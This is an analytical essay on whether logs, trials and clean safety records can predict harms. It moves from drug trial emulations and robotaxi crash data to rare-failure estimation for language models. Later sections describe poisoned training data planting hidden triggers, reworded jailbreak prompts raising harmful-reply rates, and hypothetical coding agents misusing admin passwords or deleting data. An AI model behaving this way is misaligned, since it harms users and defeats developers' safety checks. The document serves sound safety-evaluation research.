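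In IMPACT, the treatment helped in the trial but looked harmful in the records, and neither result is likely to be due to chance alone. One possible reason is that patients in the trial had to stop their usual maintenance drugs when they were assigned a treatment. Stopping suddenly can cause temporary problems, and patients in the records didn't have to do it. Doctors may also have given the treatment to sicker patients. Adjustment lowered the ratio from 1.22 to 1.13, so differences in severity that the claims didn't record might explain more of the gap. Wang and Schneeweiss say that such causes are hard to separate from each other and from chance.

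### What counts as agreement

The project used three pass-or-fail measures as well as the correlation.

Two studies have significance agreement if they would lead to the same verdict. Of the 32 pairs, 24 agreed. Six of these agreed only partially, because the emulation met the trial's standard for showing that a drug is no worse than the alternative but also suggested that it is better. SAVOR-TIMI counts as agreement, even though the records showed a 19 percent benefit that the trial did not find.

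Estimate agreement means that the emulation's estimate falls inside the trial's 95 percent confidence interval. Of the 32 pairs, 21 meet this criterion, including LEADER but not DAPA-CKD.

Two results have standardized difference agreement if chance could plausibly explain the gap between them. The analyst divides the difference between the logarithms of the two hazard ratios by its standard error, and the pair passes if the result is between −1.96 and 1.96, as it was for 24 pairs. DAPA-CKD passes this time because its emulation was so imprecise that it would have agreed with a wide range of trial results. The emulation's confidence interval runs from nearly halving the risk to raising it by a quarter.

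Even a perfect emulation would sometimes fail to match its trial by chance. If researchers ran the same trial twice with equal precision, the second estimate would fall inside the first one's 95 percent confidence interval only about 83 percent of the time. If each trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the two would agree on statistical significance only 68 percent of the time. The standardized difference is the easiest measure to interpret, because a perfect method would pass it 95 percent of the time. RCT-DUPLICATE passed it 75 percent of the time, so chance can't explain all of its failures.

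The correlation can also mislead because an error shared by all the emulations doesn't lower it. If every emulation had reported exactly half the trial's hazard ratio, the correlation of the log ratios would still be 1. The correlation can depend on a few unusual trials, too. When Wang and Schneeweiss removed one or two possible outliers, they got correlations from 0.44 to 0.86.

The average difference between the trials and the emulations was almost zero (0.01 on a logarithmic scale), but someone deciding about a single drug needs to know how large the error might be for that drug. The range that should contain 95 percent of the differences ran from −0.38 to 0.39, so a trial's ratio could be anywhere from about two thirds to one and a half times the ratio from the records. If the ratio from the records is 0.85, the trial's could be as low as 0.58 or as high as 1.26. The average is near zero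 because the errors go in both directions. In the records, for example, the drug tested in ONTARGET looked too good and the one tested in IMPACT looked too bad, so a regulator who relied on the records would have been wrong about both drugs.

Older comparisons, mostly of studies that were not designed to imitate a trial, show the same pattern. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* combined 29 reviews and found that observational results were typically 0.92 times the trials' results, but observational and trial results differed extremely in 43 percent of the comparisons.

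### A broader sample

The RCT-DUPLICATE team chose trials that were easy to emulate. In *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched the medical literature for every emulation of a named trial and found 106 pairs of emulations and trials in 49 studies. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 pairs with more closely matched designs. The review is only partly a new test, because 29 of the pairs came from RCT-DUPLICATE.

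On average, the emulations' ratios were 0.97 times the trials', which is again reassuring. But in 18 of the 106 pairs, one result was more than 1.43 times the other. The errors also varied with the outcome. For blood clots in the veins, the emulations' ratios were about 24 percent lower than the trials', which made treatments look better than they were. For respiratory outcomes, they were 20 percent higher, based on only five pairs.

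Cancer trials seem harder to emulate. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target trial emulation in oncology*, checked 21 emulations and found that only 9 matched the trial on both statistical significance and the estimate, compared with 21 of 32 in RCT-DUPLICATE. Cancer trials have long lists of entry requirements, such as laboratory results and organ function, and the emulations could apply only 40 percent of them.

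All of these figures may be too favorable. Only 17 of the 49 studies in the larger review had a public protocol or registration. If an emulation misses a trial result that the researcher already knows, the researcher can try another analysis or never publish. Most emulations also have no actual trial to compare with. Wang and colleagues rejected 541 articles after reading them in full, 446 of them because the trial being imitated was hypothetical.

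### Predicting yesterday's game

The physician Vinay Prasad argues in *Time to rename target trials, 'observational studies'* that matching a trial's result proves little when the result is already known. He considers emulated trials ordinary observational studies under a new name. He also argues that 60 to 80 percent agreement with randomized trials is not good enough, because nobody knows which 20 to 40 percent of the answers are wrong.

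The first part of this criticism is largely right. RCT-DUPLICATE finished only two of its 32 emulations before the trial's result was public.

| Trial | Prediction from records | Trial's result |
|---|---|---|
| CAROLINA (diabetes) | 0.91 (0.79–1.05) | 0.98 (0.84–1.14) |
| PRONOUNCE (prostate cancer) | 1.35 (0.94–1.93) | 1.28 (0.59–2.79) |

Both predictions passed all three measures. But neither trial found a clear difference between its treatments, so neither pair tests whether records can predict a real benefit or harm. For PRONOUNCE, any prediction from 0.59 to 2.79 would have counted as estimate agreement. The team had started on five more predictions by 2023. *Assessing the use of observational methods and real-world data* (Wallach, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes a second group's attempt to predict the results of two unfinished trials, including PRONOUNCE.

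Wang and colleagues cite an older survey of 16 comparisons in which a study using routine health records came out before the trial. These earlier studies tended to overstate how much treatments reduced deaths. They were not designed to emulate trials, so timing errors may explain part of the overstatement.

Prasad's demand for nearly 100 percent agreement is too strict, since even repeated trials don't agree that often. Prasad also lists recent failures, including emulations that found benefits from the influenza drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu), from GLP-1 drugs (a class used for diabetes and weight loss) in Alzheimer's disease, and from statins in dementia. This list can't show how often the method fails, because it omits the successes. Each case is still worth examining to see whether the emulation and the trial addressed the same question.

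### Oseltamivir in severe influenza

Prasad describes an emulation that found a huge reduction in deaths among severely ill hospitalized adults, and a randomized trial that found no benefit in the same population. The description fits *Oseltamivir Treatment vs Supportive Care for Seasonal Influenza Requiring Hospitalization* (Bai, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and the international trial REMAP-CAP, which released its results in 2026.

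| | Hospital records | REMAP-CAP |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 11,073 adults in Ontario hospitals, about 7 percent of them in intensive care within 48 hours | 442 patients aged 12 or older, all needing support for breathing or circulation |
| Comparison | Oseltamivir on the day of admission or the next day, or neither | Oseltamivir for 5 or 10 days, or no antiviral |
| Time since first symptoms | Not among the factors adjusted for | Five days for the typical patient |
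| Outcome | Death in the hospital | Death within 90 days |
| Deaths with the drug | 3.5% | 19.8% (5 days), 19.4% (10 days) |
| Deaths without it | 4.9% | 13.7% |

After adjustment, the records showed 1.8 fewer deaths per 100 patients with the drug. In the trial, the odds of death were roughly twice as high with it, and REMAP-CAP announced that the drug had met the preset threshold for inferiority.

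Almost everyone in the records was less ill than everyone in the trial. A drug that blocks the virus could help early in the illness but do nothing, or cause harm, once the lungs are failing. There is a hint of this in the trial, where the evidence of harm was much less convincing among patients who entered within five days of their first symptoms, according to ContagionLive's *REMAP-CAP and the Tamiflu “Pre-Release”* (2026).

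The trial's result is also uncertain, partly because the group without the drug had only about 17 deaths. The SGEM (2026), an emergency medicine podcast, notes that the patients given oseltamivir were sicker at the start and that only 79 of the 139 sites were willing to withhold the drug. When the researchers compared patients only where both options were available, the apparent harm was much smaller and the estimate was very imprecise. The podcast still concludes that doctors should not routinely give the drug to patients this ill, which seems reasonable when a trial gives no sign of benefit.

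The emulation could still have been wrong about its own patients. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they probably did not remove all the immortal time bias. If doctors preferred to give the drug to patients who came in soon after falling ill, and those patients were more likely to survive anyway, the analysis would attribute the effect of early arrival to the drug. The researchers named a different trial, RECOVERY, as the proper check on their result and completed their analysis without knowing what it would find. ContagionLive reported in September 2026 that RECOVERY was continuing its influenza comparisons, after its monitoring committee had looked at the REMAP-CAP data.

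So this case is weak evidence that emulation gives wrong answers. It is better evidence that people apply answers to patients unlike those studied, which can also happen with trials. According to Monash University's *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer*, intensive care units had been using oseltamivir based on trials in less ill patients.

### GLP-1 drugs and Alzheimer's disease

Prasad reports that emulated trials found a benefit from GLP-1 drugs against Alzheimer's disease, and that randomized data on more than 3,000 people then showed none. The post does not name the studies or say whom they enrolled, so readers cannot tell from it whether the results conflict. A drug might lower the chance of developing Alzheimer's without slowing it in people who already have it. If the emulations followed healthy people until a first diagnosis, and the randomized trial measured how fast patients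 declined, both results could be correct. If both studied the same kind of patient for the same length of time and measured the same outcome, the emulations were probably wrong.

A defender of emulation could make the same excuse for almost any disagreement, because two studies always differ in some way and the difference can usually be found afterwards.

### Can anyone tell in advance?

Defenders of emulation reply to critics like Prasad that most failures occur because the emulation was poorly executed or addressed a different question from the trial. There is good evidence that execution is often poor. Huang and colleagues looked at 54 emulations of cancer treatments and found a risk of immortal time bias in 30 of them, although preventing that bias is one of the main reasons to emulate a trial.

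The evidence about mismatched questions is mixed. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials*, analyzed 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs. They measured how much the results varied beyond chance, on a scale where 1 means no more than chance. The pairs scored 1.9. After the researchers accounted for three features of the trials, the score fell to 1.003, so almost no unexplained disagreement remained:

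- treatment that began in the hospital, where insurance claims don't record drugs
- patients having to stop their usual drugs when the trial assigned a treatment
- a drug effect that took a long time to appear

This defense is weaker than it looks, because Heyard and colleagues chose the three features from 1,024 possible combinations after all the results were known. With only 29 pairs, some combination might fit well by luck. They used cross-validation, which tests a model on pairs left out when fitting it, but that only partly protects against a lucky fit.

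In the 29 pairs, stopping the usual drugs explained more of the disagreement than any other single feature. In the larger review of 106 pairs, it had no measurable association with the size or direction of the gap, though only 10 pairs had the feature. The review's best model, which used three features, explained about 10 percent of the variation. Wang and colleagues conclude that mismatched designs are the main cause of disagreement, even though their own figures leave most of it unexplained.

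The label "close emulation" has similar problems. The RCT-DUPLICATE team defined it after seeing the results, and it reduced the unexplained variation only from 1.9 to 1.72. ONTARGET was listed as a close emulation, although the records showed a 17 percent benefit and the trial found none. The team judged one of the criteria, a delayed drug effect, from published graphs of the trial's results, so nobody can apply it before the trial is finished unless other research has already shown how quickly the drug works.

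Researchers can check most of the other criteria in advance. A trial's protocol says whether treatment starts in the hospital and whether patients must stop taking their other drugs. Researchers can also compare the patients in the records with those in the trial beforehand. Two of the emulations in the larger review used records in which almost 99 percent of patients were men to imitate trials in which 66 percent were, and the results of both disagreed with those of their trials.

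Control outcomes, for which researchers already know the true answer, were a poor guide to whether an emulation would match its trial. RCT-DUPLICATE checked 35 of them, and 29 came out as expected. Of the six that did not, five belonged to emulations that matched their trials well. The IMPACT emulation correctly showed little difference in pneumonia, its control outcome, but got the direction of the main result wrong.

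To test the defenders' reply fairly, researchers would rate whether each new emulation closely matches its trial, then publish that rating and their prediction before the trial's results are known. If they rate closeness only afterwards, they can explain away any failed prediction by saying that the emulation and the trial addressed different questions.

### An earlier test in economics

Economists have faced the same problem. In 1986 Robert LaLonde took a randomized experiment on job training, replaced its control group with people from ordinary surveys, and applied the statistical corrections that economists then relied on. The corrections worked badly when their results were compared with the experiment's. A reader's comment under Prasad's post credits LaLonde's paper with persuading a generation of economists to stop adding mathematics to observational data and to look for natural experiments,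 where some accident had assigned people to groups almost at random.

LaLonde's design has an advantage over most medical comparisons. Both analyses use the same treated people and differ only in the comparison group, so differences between trial patients and ordinary patients cannot explain why the results disagree.

### Paired tests for AI

The medical figures can't be applied directly to AI. The correlation of 0.93 comes from comparing carefully chosen drug trials with insurance claims, and even within medicine the agreement varies with the outcome and the source of the data. A developer who correctly predicts from logs how a new model will affect users' ratings has learned little about whether logs can predict its effect on data loss.

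Few AI developers seem to have published both a log-based estimate and a randomized trial of the same question. OpenAI's checks of its replay forecasts measure how well the forecasts predict the rate of flagged replies, not whether a log can show which of two systems causes more harm. Anthropic's log comparison and its study with paid testers both favored the automated check over human approval, but they measured different things, so neither can be used to judge the other's accuracy. Dudík and colleagues compared estimates with known answers, but only in logs that could not contain hidden confounding.

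Companies could run LaLonde's test cheaply because they already run many randomized experiments on their products. Suppose a company has randomly given a new coding model to some users. An analyst who has not seen the result gets logs of those users' sessions, along with logs from people outside the experiment who chose the old model themselves. The analyst adjusts for whatever the logs contain, estimates the new model's effect, and rates how closely the comparison imitates the experiment. The company then compares the estimate with the experiment's result.

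After enough of these tests, the company would know how large its errors tend to be for each kind of question. Suppose the logs' risk ratios are usually within 22 percent of the experiments' for rejected code changes, but often off by a factor of 2 for accidental deletions. If the company then estimates from its logs that a new model leaves both rates unchanged, it can be fairly confident that rejections will rise by no more than about a fifth, but deletions might double. Averaging the errors over both kinds of question would make the estimate for rejections look less reliable than it is and the estimate for deletions look more reliable.

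Each kind of question needs many comparisons between log estimates and experiments. If nine out of ten estimates agree with their experiments, the true rate of agreement could still be anywhere from 56 to nearly 100 percent. The harm must also be common enough for the experiment to measure. If a model destroys important data once in 100,000 sessions, an experiment with 100,000 sessions in each group would produce about one case per group, which is too few to check any estimate. Companies will therefore collect most of their comparisons on frequent, minor problems, and few or none on the harms that matter most when deciding whether to release a model.

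## How much uneventful use would rule out a rare disaster?

For the worst harms, a company usually has no experiment to compare its log with, only a long record without a disaster. That record puts an upper limit on how common the disaster could be, but the limit is higher than most people would expect from the number of clean sessions.

### The rule of three

Suppose each case has the same chance p of ending in disaster, whatever happens in the other cases. The chance that n cases in a row all end well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

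(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 cases without a disaster, a company can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 case in 1,000 ends in one. If the true rate were higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Bounding a disaster's rate at 1 in 10 million takes 30 million cases without one. The next table shows what we could learn from smaller logs about a disaster that occurs once in 10 million cases.

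| Cases in the log | Disasters to expect | Chance of seeing none | Upper bound if there are none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 90% | 1 in 330,000 |
| 10 million | 1 | 37% | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 30 million | 3 | 5% | 1 in 10 million |

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that simulating 1 million conversations with their method would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, that failure would occur about 100 times a day.

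The rule also assumes that somebody notices every disaster. If graders and users notice only half of them, the company needs 60 million clean cases instead of 30 million. If they notice every disaster and the log contains one, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the company needs 47 million cases for the same bound.

### When would an audit notice something new?

An auditor may not recognize a new kind of misbehavior from a single odd reply among hundreds of thousands. Williams and colleagues therefore calculated how common a new behavior would have to be for their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations to find it. They assumed the audit would recognize any new behavior that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 samples. They accepted a 5 percent chance of missing a new behavior and divided it among up to ten such behaviors, or 0.5 percent each.

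A behavior that should appear 20 times on average will appear fewer than ten times in only 0.5 percent of samples. The detection threshold is therefore 20 in 700,000, which is 1 in 35,000, or 0.00286 percent. The audit found no new behavior, so the researchers concluded that none was more common than that.

The conclusion depends on the audit never missing a behavior that has ten examples in the sample. The only evidence for this is that the audit can find calculator hacking, which at GPT-5.4's rate would appear almost 250 times in a sample of this size. If the audit needed 100 examples instead of ten, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 5,500.

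Even with perfect recall, a behavior just below the threshold could occur more than 28,000 times a day on a service with a billion daily messages. A developer may accept that rate for a minor fault, but the threshold cannot rule out a harm that must not happen even once.

### From aircraft software to self-driving cars

Engineers faced the same difficulty with computers that control aircraft. A common requirement for such systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that testing could not feasibly demonstrate such reliability.

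In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article about their report, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough to release.

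Safe fleets would also often fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would pass only 5 percent of the time. A fleet with half the human death rate would pass 22 percent of the time, and one with a tenth of the human rate would pass 74 percent of the time. Allowing some deaths would make the test fairer, but it would require more miles. To measure a death rate near the human one to within 20 percent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take almost 9 billion miles of driving.

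### What 271 million miles have settled

The robotaxi company Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
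| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row represents about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. The company omits a crash from this row if it has not obtained the police report in time, so the count could be slightly low. But even 6 crashes would be a reduction of about 90 percent.

The human benchmark comes from police records and covers only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo's cars use, excluding freeways. Because crash rates vary within a city, the company gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate of injury crashes because people don't report about 32 percent of them to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's cars would have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 82 percent, so the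 conclusion doesn't depend on it. The company made no such correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those measures than they are.

The mileage data cannot be adjusted for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it shows whether the cars improve on current traffic, but not whether they drive better than a careful, sober person.

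The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, made a separate comparison. For *Rise of the machines*, its researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of every crash that self-driving car companies had reported to the federal government from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78 percent of the 736 crashes in their final sample to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, as Smart Cities Dive notes. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

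The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, but an increase of 4 percent in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. Teoh and colleagues compared the cars with drivers across each whole urban area. If the cars drove mostly in the busiest parts of San Francisco, that comparison would make them look worse there than they are.

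Together, these studies are strong evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries on city streets than the human drivers around them, but they do not settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo says it has too few miles to test for a difference in deaths and does not report deaths separately. The IIHS data contained no fatal crash in 50 million miles, but that shows only that the cars' death rate is below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate.

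The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The figures combine every version of the software since driverless service began, so they can't show whether the latest version is safe. The company uses separate tests and a written safety argument to decide whether to release a new version.

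AI developers usually have less accident data than developers of self-driving cars. Car crashes are hard to miss, and police records provide a human crash rate for comparison. But there is often no reliable count of how many times a coding agent has mistakenly deleted data, and no record of how often human programmers make the same mistake.

### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three uses only a system's clean record. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, calls this unrealistic because nobody would put a car on the road without many precautions. It recommends asking instead how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had.

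Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to calculate how much uneventful use is enough. The engineers state how confident they were before the system went into use, for example 90 percent confident that disasters occur in at most 1 in 100 million cases. The company wants to be 95 percent confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million. Many detailed sets of beliefs fit the engineers' statement, and the method uses the least favorable one. Here, that is a 90 percent chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 100 million and a 10 percent chance that it is just above 1 in 10 million, because among rates over the company's limit, the lowest is the most likely to produce a clean record by luck.

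Let θ be the engineers' confidence, ε the rate they claim and t the company's target. After n clean cases, the confidence that the rate is no higher than t is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − t)ⁿ]

| Earlier confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100 million | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence in at most 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8 million |
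| 95% | None |

Earlier evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but it has to be strong to reduce it at all. In the last row, the engineers' confidence is already enough without the log. Engineers who started with 90 percent confidence would reach only 90.8 percent after a million clean cases.

The method assumes that the engineers have good grounds for their confidence about failures they have never seen. For an aircraft or a car, those grounds might include a backup system or an analysis of how each part can break. It is much harder to justify 90 percent confidence that a language model fails at most once in 100 million cases, because nobody can yet derive such a guarantee from its design. The formula gives the same 8 million whether the engineers justified the 90 percent or guessed it.

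### Measuring failures before they happen

A language model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of answering it on another attempt. If developers can measure that chance, they can learn something even from a test in which the model always refused.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test prompt is to produce a particular behavior, then use the ten riskiest prompts to predict what will happen with many more prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods, suggests that the highest risk grows in a regular pattern as the number of prompts increases.

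Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. A tenfold increase in prompts has halved the exponent. If it keeps halving, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts might never see the harmful reply, but could predict that a larger release would produce it.

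The researchers tried this with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Of all their forecasts of the highest risk, 34 percent were too low, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. In most of these tests, they measured the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence, because calculating that takes much less computation than calculating the chance of any harmful answer.

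These results are useful for a warning system, but a factor of ten is a large error when the decision depends on the rate. The researchers did not test forecasts beyond a thousandfold increase in prompts, while a developer might need to forecast from thousands of prompts to billions. The method assumes that people will ask the same kinds of things after release as in the test, and that the pattern among the ten riskiest prompts continues among prompts nobody has tried. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular password, ordinary prompts may not reveal this.

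In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of samples needed to measure each prompt's risk. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful replies more often. They then reweight that version's replies by how likely the original model was to write them, as an analyst reweights an old system's log.

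Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 10 percent of the time, and the original is a thousand times less likely to write each of those answers, which makes its rate 1 in 10,000. In 500 samples, the unsafe version would produce about 50 harmful answers to learn from, while the original would probably produce none. In the researchers' experiments, this approach needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results of ordinary sampling.

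They also showed how misleading a single attempt can be. They gave several small models 313 harmful requests without any trick to get around the models' training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of them harmfully when they took only its most likely reply. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. When another model reworded one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19 percent.

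Angell and colleagues then accurately predicted the highest risk in one set of prompts from the risks in another. But this was an easy test. The prompts were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, divided at random, so nearly every "unseen" prompt was a rewording of a request they had already measured. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable grader, and it assumes that the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. If the alteration makes rude answers more common but doesn't do the same for a rare kind of sabotage, a few hundred samples will probably contain no sabotage, and the estimate for it will be zero.

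Methods that search for dangerous prompts have a similar problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds that one such method often fails to find any trigger for the rarest outputs, so its estimate falls to zero, which a developer could easily mistake for a sign of safety.

A search can estimate the probability of a rare failure with fewer tests when bad behavior comes in degrees. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looked for prompts that make a model write far too much or repeat itself. Their method keeps the prompts with the most extreme replies, makes variations of them, and repeats the process. If it keeps the top tenth in each of three rounds, and a fifth of the final prompts cross the limit, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. Such an estimate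 can take as few as 200 tests. But the prompts are artificial, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities are not rates in real use. Excessive length also suits this method unusually well, because a reply can be slightly too long. An agent that deletes a live database may show no milder misbehavior from which a search could start.

### Many copies, one flaw

The rule of three applies to independent cases. Human drivers are roughly independent, because one driver's mistake does not usually cause thousands of others to make it on the same day. But copies of an AI model have the same weights and often the same instructions, so a situation that makes one copy fail may make all of them fail.

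Suppose a coding agent handles 300,000 sessions a day and has run for 100 days without a disaster. The rule of three seems to show that fewer than 1 session in 10 million ends in one. But suppose the agent has a flaw that matters only when a popular database program changes the meaning of a command, which happens about once every 1,000 days. On the day of the change, the agent destroys data in every session. The first 100 days have a 90 percent chance of including no such change. Yet in the long run 1 session in 1,000 ends in disaster, which is 10,000 times the supposed limit.

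Because the danger depends on the day, the company's 30 million sessions amount to only 100 independent cases, so it can only be confident that the chance of a disastrous day is below 3 percent. Doubling the number of sessions per day would not change this limit.

Repeated use by the same customers causes a similar problem. If the 30 million sessions came from 30,000 accounts, and a disaster depends on how a customer has set up the agent, the company has at most 30,000 independent cases. The limit is then 1 account in 10,000.

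Attackers can also make a rare failure common. Perhaps only one ordinary message in 10 million contains the words that get a model to reveal something dangerous. Once somebody posts those words online, thousands of people can send them the same afternoon, and every copy of the model may respond the same way. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model, but their forecasts do not account for this.

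## Does past behavior still count when the system or its setting changes?

Suppose two coding agents, A and B, behave identically unless they can reach a company's administrator passwords. A leaves the passwords alone, while B uses them whenever it gets stuck. If no logged session gave an agent access to such passwords, A and B would have produced the same log, so a developer can't tell from the log which agent it has.

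Bayes' theorem gives the same result in numbers:

odds of B after seeing the log = odds of B before × (chance of this log from B / chance of this log from A)

The fraction on the right is 1 because both agents would produce this log with the same probability. If the developer thought there was a 10 percent chance that it had agent B, it should still think so after a billion clean sessions.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on managing AI risks, cites a finding that 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can be enough to make it respond badly to particular prompts. Until someone enters one of those prompts, the model's log may look the same as a sound model's.

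Taken alone, the argument that past behavior gives no reason to expect similar behavior in new cases would also mean that nobody could expect a drug that helped a thousand patients to help the next one. Everyone who learns from experience assumes some connection between the cases they have seen and the ones they haven't, so the developer needs to state which connection it assumes and how it could test that assumption.

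### What could connect the seen to the unseen

One possible assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar situations lead to similar behavior. Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed this about neighboring point totals in the Wisconsin risk assessment. A developer can test the assumption by hiding part of the log and predicting it from the rest, for example by using shorter sessions to predict what happens in sessions of more than 50 commands. A failed prediction shows that the assumption is wrong, but a successful one supports it only up to the length of the longest logged sessions, and the developer still has to guess about longer ones. It is also often unclear which situations are similar. For example, a developer may not know whether an agent would treat a password file more like a settings file or more like something off limits.

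A developer might instead rely on similarities in how its models are trained. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with the company's earlier models suggests that severe, widespread misalignment is unlikely in its newer ones. It also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". A developer can test whether behavior carries over by predicting each new model's behavior from its predecessors' and later checking the prediction. But each new model provides only one test, however many conversations it has, and a fault that nobody noticed in the earlier models will make the prediction look more accurate than it was.

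Knowledge of the system's internal workings would be better than either. An engineer can read the code of a gate that refuses commands with risk scores above 0.94 and know what it will do with any score. A language model's behavior depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read this way. Researchers can test a method for examining those numbers by planting a hidden trigger in one copy of a model and seeing whether colleagues can use the method to find it. Success would be good evidence that the method can find similar triggers, but weaker evidence that it can find faults nobody planted.

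### A new version of a medical model

In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) show how much a developer can learn about an updated medical model from a randomized trial of earlier ones. Their main example is software that warns doctors when a patient may be about to develop a disease such as sepsis. The trial randomly assigns each hospital one of several models, or no model. If a model in the trial raised alerts for a certain kind of patient and the updated model would too, the trial contains relevant outcomes.

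Those outcomes may not carry over exactly, because doctors tend to ignore a model that raises many false alarms. The same alert could therefore help a patient more if it came from a better model. Chen and Oberst handle this with four assumptions:

- A model affects patients only through its output and its overall performance, which a single number such as accuracy can summarize.
- For the same patient and the same output, better performance never leads to a worse outcome.
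- When a model raises no alert, doctors act as they would without it.
- Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum, such as 0 for death and 1 for survival.

With these assumptions, outcomes after an alert from a model less accurate than the update give a lower limit on outcomes with the update, and outcomes after an alert from a more accurate model give an upper limit. If no trialed model did what the update would do for some patients, their survival rate with the update could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

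The researchers' simulation has four equal-sized groups of patients. Group 1 is the most likely to develop the disease and group 4 the least. The last column of the table shows the results of applying their formulas to the simulation's true values, which leaves out sampling error.

| Model | Raises alerts for | Accuracy | True survival | Survival implied by the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts (in the trial) | Nobody | 32.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
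| First model (in the trial) | Group 2 | 42.5% | 43.6% | 43.6% |
| Second model (in the trial) | Groups 3 and 4 | 37.5% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Update A | Groups 2, 3 and 4 | 47.5% | 71.1% | 70.4–82.5% |
| Update B | Groups 1 and 2 | 62.5% | 48.1% | 36.1–62.5% |

Hospitals could adopt update A without another trial if they trust the assumptions, because even its lower limit is better than any trialed model's result. Update B is more accurate but saves fewer patients, because it raises alerts for the group that doctors already watch closely, where an alert does little good. No trialed model raised alerts for that group, so the trial can't establish whether B is better or worse than the second model.

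The trial can also expose some false assumptions. If two trialed models raise alerts for the same patients, and those patients do worse with the more accurate model, the second assumption is wrong. The researchers can check the third by comparing patients who got no alert from a model with similar patients in hospitals that had no model. A difference would suggest that getting no alert affects doctors, perhaps by reassuring them. Passing these tests gives the assumptions some support, but an update could still be so much better than the trialed models that doctors stop checking its output.

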